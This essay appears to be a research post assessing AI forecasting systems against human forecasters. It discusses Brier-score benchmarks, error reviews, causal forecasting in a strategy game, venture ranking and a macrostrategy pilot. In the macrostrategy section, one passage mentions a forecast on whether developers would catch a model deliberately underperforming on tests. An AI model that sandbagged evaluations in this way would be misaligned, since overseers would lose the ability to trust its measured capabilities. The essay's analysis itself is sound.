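| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was the most accurate model when it did its own research, but its score worsened by 0.022 when it had to use the summaries. Its lead came from finding better evidence, as de Neufville would expect. However, the models' scores also differed by as much as 0.022 when they all had the same evidence. That is a large gap, since Liptay and colleagues estimate that an improvement of 0.010 is equivalent to being ten percentage points better on every question.

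Gemini's results also suggest that judgment matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.129 and the previous version 0.138 with the same summaries and detailed advice on forecasting, so the newer model must have made better use of them. Better research therefore accounts for only part of AI's progress in forecasting. We don't know whether AI's judgment is worse than people's, because Liptay and colleagues report no human scores on these questions. A better test would give Pros and models the same summaries and compare their forecasts.

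FutureSearch also built a stronger system that averages several runs, uses forecasts on related questions and corrects for known biases. It scored 0.119, against 0.130 for Opus on the same 1,367 questions. A model that rated the written explanations listed reasons the forecast might be wrong among the three most prominent features in 38% of the stronger system's explanations and 10% of Opus's. But FutureSearch designed the format of those explanations, which may account for much of the difference. The company also sells AI forecasts, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have tuned the system too closely to these questions.

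### The errors that experts found

Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of Opus's worst forecasts, including many on which the stronger system had done much better. They found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Some were mistakes about how to forecast, such as trusting a past pattern after the process behind it had been disrupted. In others, Opus misread what political and business leaders wanted or misjudged whether they would do what they said.

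One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new national strike by the end of 2025. They were already on a two-week warning strike, and the union's president had said the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back." Opus put the probability of a new strike at 72%. The president had also said the union would meet again before deciding, which Opus noted during its research but left out of its final reasoning. The stronger system put the probability at 30%, citing progress in the talks and the coming Christmas break. There was no new strike, and the union signed a deal in December.

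Another question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on recycling and waste that it had repeatedly scheduled but never voted on. Opus gave the bill a 30% chance, largely because of that record. But Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, so the government had a strong reason to want the bill passed in time. The house approved it 12 days before the summit opened. None of Opus's 17 searches mentioned COP30 or the climate. In a rerun, Opus found the connection but still gave only a 35% chance.

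The Brazilian case shows how hard it is to separate research from judgment. In the first run, Opus missed the evidence because it didn't think to ask why the government might want the bill now, and knowing to ask that is a matter of judgment. In the second run, it had the evidence but gave it too little weight. In both runs it relied on past frequencies, which de Neufville counts as AI's advantage.

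The 24 errors can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the reviewers looked only at forecasts that had turned out badly. Comparing Opus with a stronger system only partly avoids hindsight bias, contrary to what Liptay and colleagues say, because they picked cases where the stronger system's forecast had also turned out closer to the truth. If the real chance of a Nigerian strike was 50%, whichever system happened to lean toward the actual outcome would have looked wiser. People misread union leaders too, and nobody has counted how often the Pros would have made the same mistakes.

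### Irreducible error

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a different reason why AI and top human forecasters might end up equally accurate. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that these events are partly random, so much of the forecasting error is irreducible, and that people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

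The Brier score makes the idea precise. If p is the best probability that anyone could give with the available evidence, a forecaster who says f has an expected score of

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

A skilled enough forecaster can reduce the first term to zero but cannot reduce the second, which is the 0.21 in the earlier example of an event with a 70% chance.

Scores alone don't show how much of the error is irreducible. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, notes that superforecasters score 68.9 on ForecastBench's index, where 50 is the score for always answering 50% and 100 is perfection. Some or nearly all of the gap between 68.9 and 100 may be impossible for anyone to close. Liptay and colleagues faced the same problem when they had Opus answer 200 especially hard questions eight times each. On 89 of them, all eight answers were on the wrong side of 50%. The researchers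 couldn't tell whether the evidence was missing, Opus misread it, or something unlikely happened.

FutureSearch's stronger system did better with the same store of documents, which suggests that individual AI models had not reached the limit. That result doesn't show whether a team of Pros had reached it. The prediction allows the humans to work in teams and use simple automated tools, much as the Pros do, and the Metaculus results so far fit it. They would also fit a steady improvement in AI that happened to be passing the human level in 2026. Astral Codex Ten expected to have a good idea within a year of which explanation was right, and a decisive answer within two.

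If the bots leveled off at the Pros' standard, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of forecasting, but the head-to-head score couldn't show that the bots had leveled off. Pros can use AI, so they could match the bots by adopting their forecasts while both sides kept improving. It would be stronger evidence if the bots' scores stopped improving on questions of similar difficulty even when they had better models and more information.

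Astral Codex Ten suggests that if AI forecasting levels off at the human level, there might be something special about that level, and AI might stall there in research and persuasion too. That doesn't follow if forecasting stops improving because of chance. Mathematical proofs don't involve such randomness, and de Neufville points out that language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics.

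A levelling-off would also make forecasting scores less useful as evidence about judgment. If the best bots and the best people were both near the limit, they would score almost the same even if one side understood the world much better, just as two students of different ability can both get full marks on an easy exam. We would then need a harder test to distinguish them.

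## Tests closer to strategic work: causal questions, choosing projects and AI policy

Most questions in ForecastBench and Metaculus's tournaments are about what will happen, but a strategist also needs to know what would happen under each of several choices. Researchers have begun to test AI on questions closer to the kind a strategist faces, but the tests are small and few of them include strong human forecasters.

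### When a conditional forecast misleads

In the November post, Alexander imagines someone in 2025 who wants to know whether a Democratic win in 2026 would hurt the US economy. This person would naturally ask how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if the Democrats win, but the answer could be "very likely" even if a Democratic win does no harm. The Democrats might win because the economy is already bad under a Republican president, and it might then stay bad.

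A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the economy in 2026 is equally likely to be weak or strong, and the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if it is weak and 40% if it is strong. Whoever wins, a weak economy has a 70% chance of being bad in 2027 and a strong one has a 20% chance. The correct conditional forecast of a bad economy in 2027 is then about 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose. The causal forecast is 45% either way, because the election makes no difference to the economy.

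To get the 45%, the forecaster has to keep the chance of a weak economy at 50% for both election results. More generally, if z stands for the background conditions that affect both an event X and an outcome Y, then

P(Y if someone brings about X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

where the sum runs over every combination of conditions. An ordinary conditional forecast weights the combinations by P(z | X) instead, so the election result counts as evidence about the economy.

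People at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested something like this to Alexander. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which would be a huge amount of work for people but would cost only somewhat more with an AI system. At least one company already tries a version of it, though there are no studies of how well it works. Choosing which conditions to include requires a theory of how the economy works, which computing power alone doesn't provide. A forecaster who leaves out a common cause keeps the distortion it creates, and one who holds fixed something the election itself changes, such as tax policy, hides part of the election's effect.

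A user could also ask for the causal answer. FutureSearch added this feature after seeing a draft of the July Astral Codex Ten post, but the people at the institute weren't excited about relying on such a prompt.

According to Alexander, AI systems that the institute tested in about late 2025 did significantly worse on even ordinary conditional questions than on standard questions, and seemed not to fully understand the concept. The people at the institute expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, and wouldn't guess how it compared with the average smart person. The institute is working on a new benchmark for this. Until it has results, parity on standard questions is weak evidence of parity on the questions a decision maker would ask.

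### A strategy game with saved positions

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) scores causal forecasts against real outcomes in Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. This is possible because researchers can reload a saved game and replay it with one event changed, whereas they can't rerun an election with a different winner.

The forecaster reads a report on the state of a game at turn 60, with tables, past trends and maps. It then answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilization called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Models can't search the web, so none can do well by reading more than the others. The nine models in the main comparison, all from 2025, could read the reports almost perfectly, so their mistakes came from forecasting.

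For the causal questions, the researchers copied a saved game, made one change, and let the altered game run. The change either switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Each model made one forecast without knowing about the change and one knowing about it, and the researchers compared both with what happened in the altered game. The "intervention gain" is how much more accurate the forecast was when the model knew about the change. It was positive for all nine models, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

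So the models adjusted in the right direction on average, but it is hard to say how well, because the researchers don't report how much a perfect forecaster would have gained. In a check on Claude Opus 4.5, adding an "if" clause with no real content left the model's Brier score almost unchanged (0.165 against 0.169), but telling it about the republic worsened the score to 0.360. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was reacting to the content of the condition, not just to the word "if." That seems right, but 0.360 is far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, and they don't explain how it fits with the positive gains.

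The test also leaves out the difficulty in the election example. The models know that something outside the game imposed the change, so they can't mistake a symptom for a cause. Testing for that mistake would require games in which civilizations became republics on their own. The researchers plan to add such games but haven't released any.

The results on longer horizons bear more directly on premise 3, that forecasting skill carries over to causal, long-range and unprecedented questions. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 at 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 and 0.264 at 210. At the two longer horizons, they would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between accuracy in Freeciv and accuracy on ForecastBench's dataset questions was 0.63 at 30 turns, 0.17 at 150 and 0.48 at 210. With so few models these figures are noisy, but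 they suggest that short-range accuracy only loosely predicts long-range accuracy.

The models also badly underestimated the risk of disaster. At the longest horizons, when they gave a civilization's treasury a 10% chance of falling below a certain level, it did so about half the time. Someone planning with those forecasts would hold far too little in reserve.

There is no useful human comparison yet. Ten members of the public tried 24 numeric questions, and their combined error was 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Lee and colleagues call this human test a feasibility check and describe the two interventions as demonstrations. They warn that Freeciv's rules are fixed and its computer players follow set rules, so skill at the game may not transfer to a world with adaptive opponents. Alexander hopes, more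 modestly, that the game will show roughly how much accuracy AI loses between standard and causal questions. That loss could be similar in the real world even though the real world is harder, but nobody has checked.

### Choosing between ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested the ranking of proposals, which investors and grantmakers do every day. The test was to predict which of 30 US technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money, so nobody knew the outcomes.

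The evaluators saw anonymous project summaries of about 500 words. Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The researchers also had 346 managers make three comparisons each and combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, with no access to technology.

The main measure was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45, the managers together 0.19 and the worst investor 0.04. Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor.

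Gemini's advantage over the managers is clear (p = 0.001), but its advantage over the best investor falls just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.063). Gemini was the best of 19 models, so some of its lead is probably luck. The average model scored 0.51, close to the best investor. The models' correlations were slightly lower on a second set of 26 projects, which no people ranked. Three students or recent graduates are poor substitutes for experienced venture capitalists, and another AI model, GPT-5, wrote the summaries that everyone read.

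The managers did much better on a measure that investors might care about more, which was the money raised by each evaluator's top five picks as a share of what the best possible five raised. The managers' picks captured 85%, about as much as those of many leading models, while the best investor's captured only 50%. Projects raised between $10 and almost $482,000, and one accounted for about 41% of the money raised by the top five, so picking that project added a lot to an evaluator's score. An evaluator could therefore rank the projects poorly overall and still identify the few that raised the most.

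Csaszar and colleagues say that their results apply best to early screening, where evaluators compare standardized proposals and the market decides the outcome. That would already be useful to a foundation with a thousand applications. But every Kickstarter project gets a score in dollars within weeks, while someone choosing between causes such as pandemic prevention and farm animal welfare must decide how to compare their benefits before ranking them, and may never learn whether the choice was right.

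The tournament rewarded picking the projects that would raise the most money, but those may be the ones that least need another donor. A good grant often goes to a project that would fail without it.

### Turning AI strategy into forecasting questions

A member of the FutureSearch team ran a small pilot on macrostrategy in 2026. The researcher wrote twelve broad questions about AI strategy, such as whether AI will lead to an extreme concentration of power, and had models break them into narrower questions and then into ones precise enough to forecast. The researcher picked 36 of these, and Claude Opus wrote ten research questions for each. Opus then researched and forecast the five the researcher found most interesting.

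The researcher gave the models rough scores on a scale where 10 meant ready to use and 5 meant the task would need a lot of custom engineering.

| Task | Mark out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Finding important questions that inform the broad ones | 9 |
| Finding forecastable stand-ins for them | 6.5 |
| Writing research questions | 7.5 |
| Researching the answers | 7 |
| Forecasting from the evidence | 6.5 |

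Some failures were technical. Google's Gemini often wrote questions about outdated models or set deadlines too early for the answers to be interesting. Other failures were of understanding. For example, one broad question was whether AI that can help us work out what is ethically best will arrive before AI that sets the course of the long-term future. Gemini confused AI that is good at ethics with AI that does what its developers intend, and it needed prompting to consider philosophy and forecasting instead.

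Opus sometimes listed loosely relevant experiments where the question called for an argument. In one forecast, it had to judge whether AI developers would catch a model deliberately underperforming on tests without being prompted to. It gave too much weight to the UK AI Security Institute's finding of no such case in about 3,000 records, and too little to how models might change over the next two years. Experts also found errors of this kind in Bench to the Future 2, where forecasts relied on past frequencies even though the process was changing.

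The 9 gives only limited support to premise 4, which requires AI to help choose the questions. A person wrote the twelve broad questions and twice picked out the best of the models' work, tasks that call for research taste. The marks are also the impressions of one person, who sells AI forecasts and wanted funding to continue the project. A more objective way to judge a question is to measure how much its answer would change forecasters' minds. In one earlier experiment, superforecasters did this by estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 given each possible answer to a narrower question. The pilot didn't test its questions that way.

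### The record on AI progress

Any forecast about AI strategy depends on how fast AI improves, and even the best forecasters have predicted that badly. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Only one of these seven famous mathematical problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, had been solved.

AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by September. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and showed that the equations can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, found by the mathematician Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize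 Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the seven problems.

Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, so one miss proves little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, documents many more misses. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of 2027.

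These misses aren't independent, because anyone who missed the faster trend that began in 2024 would be wrong on most of the questions at once. Experts made the same mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits software forecasts from January that already looked much too conservative in early March. Lifland and Kokotajlo, however, overestimated the pace in their scenario of very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the real pace was about 65% of what they had predicted, later revised to 75%.

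A forecaster can get a good score and still miss what matters. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because the question required the Clay Mathematics Institute to accept the solution, which it does only after at least two years. Mayland found that rule "super satisfying" because it would help the Brier score.

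Mayland was right about the rule. As Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports, the institute hasn't awarded a prize for either result. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as a no, and Mayland's 2% will score 0.0004, which is nearly perfect. A government that read it as a 2% chance of AI reaching that level in mathematics would have been badly misled. (The summer forecast of 5% was presumably about finding a solution, since acceptance within 2026 was practically impossible.)

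The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces AIRO, a dashboard that forecasts AI risk using the median forecast from four leading AI models. In September it showed a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. The forecast for 2050 was 6%, compared with 2% from human experts on a similar question. Under the assumption that AI would progress faster than the models had forecast, the 2030 risk was 1.42 times as high.

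A policymaker can't infer from that factor how much safer a slowdown would be. Rapid progress might be a sign of loose regulation or an international race, and either could raise the risk in other ways. The institute has also published preliminary forecasts conditional on policies, and the same caution applies to those.

### The US-China treaty

Alexander expects institutions to "cede some of their strategic thinking to AI" if AI forecasters become clearly better than people. A business might ask an AI forecaster how much a new product would earn, and a campaign might ask how an advertisement would affect its candidate's chances. Alexander also sees AI policy and grantmaking as early uses, because many people in AI safety already take forecasts seriously.

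But in July Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander's movement was putting much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He set the forecasts aside because he thought the question fell outside the range that AI forecasters are probably good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look."

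There are decent grounds for the exclusion, since the treaty would be unprecedented and nobody has scored AI forecasters on many questions like it. The general worry also deserves more trust because people raised it before they saw these numbers, not afterwards in response to an unwelcome answer. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) argued that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

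But the same limit should apply to welcome answers. The July post expressed much less doubt about the 7% forecast on halving colds by 2040, which is also a long-range question about something unprecedented. If agreement between two AI systems was mildly reassuring for that forecast, it should also be some evidence in this case.

Alexander's other reason was that AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. Todd's evidence supports this for AI's capabilities, but whether Washington and Beijing sign a treaty is mostly a political question. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people with a strong record on AI earned it through technical predictions, and that their political predictions have mostly been worse. Faster AI progress might also frighten governments into a treaty or push them into a race, so we can't infer from the forecasters'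 past mistakes whether 1% is too high or too low.

It is reasonable to set the number aside and become less certain, but going back to whatever one believed before is special pleading. Someone who thinks the true chance is 10% should be able to say what the AI systems got wrong and name some events over the next year that would be more likely if the 10% estimate were right. For example, they could use the FutureSearch pilot's question about whether the US and China will set up a joint group to verify AI safety commitments by the end of 2027.

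Alexander could also have accepted the 1% and kept supporting the treaty. Suppose, to use invented effects, that a campaign raises the treaty's chance by one percentage point and that the treaty would halve AIRO's 6% risk by 2050. The campaign would then cut the risk by 3 in 10,000. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, the campaign would save at least 240,000 lives on average. If it raised the treaty's chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save at least 2,400. As with the forecast on colds, a funder can't tell from the 1% which of these effects is closer to the truth.

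Forecasts might also affect the treaty's chances. Harford points out that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. If donors trusted a published 1% enough to give up on the treaty, they would help make the forecast true. Harford adds that working through a forecast is valuable in itself, because it makes experts and decision makers think about the future together. An institution that hands forecasting to AI would lose some of that shared thinking.

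### Rating options and inventing them

All of these tests give the forecaster something to assess, but one commenter in an online discussion about automating strategy argued that the best strategists win by thinking of something new. In the commenter's example, US presidents of both parties had failed for two decades to get a foreign government to sign an agreement, and a forecaster might have given the agreement a 10% chance of passing within a year. Then a new ambassador met every member of the country's parliament and promised that the United States would owe them a favor if they backed the deal in public, and a year later the government signed. The commenter doubted that a language model could know enough about such a situation to come up with the winning plan.

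The person replying said that language models can also suggest ideas and search the web, and that it is hard to name a task of this kind that people can reliably do and AI can't. They agreed that some inventions will stay out of AI's reach for a while, but thought that much strategic work is more routine, like some hedge fund research. Forecasting systems can also be useful without inventing anything.

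The ambassador story is weaker evidence than it looks, since 10% events do happen and we don't hear about the ambassadors whose clever plans failed. The year's mathematics also counts against the idea that AI can only recombine what people have already worked out. It is less clear that AI can set the direction. Alpöge supplied the initial strategy for the Riemann proof, according to Daily Baltic, whereas the mathematicians coordinating OpenAI's agents didn't contribute as subject experts. An AI system working on mathematics can also try thousands of bad ideas and keep the one that works, because mathematicians can check a proof, but diplomats can't check a plan this way.

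Forecasts could serve as a rough check. The commenter suggested giving forecasters a mixed list of plans from people and AI and seeing whose they rate higher. This would be worth trying, but forecasters who rely on past frequencies might give low ratings to the most original plans, including the ambassador's.

An AI system that searches through many plans will also tend to overestimate the one it rates highest. Suppose it generates 1,000 plans that each have a 10% chance of working, and its forecasts are typically off by five percentage points in either direction. The highest-rated plan will appear to have about a 26% chance, only because its forecast has the largest upward error. The overestimate grows with the number of plans the system compares. Having other systems forecast the top few plans again would correct some of it, but errors that the systems share would remain.
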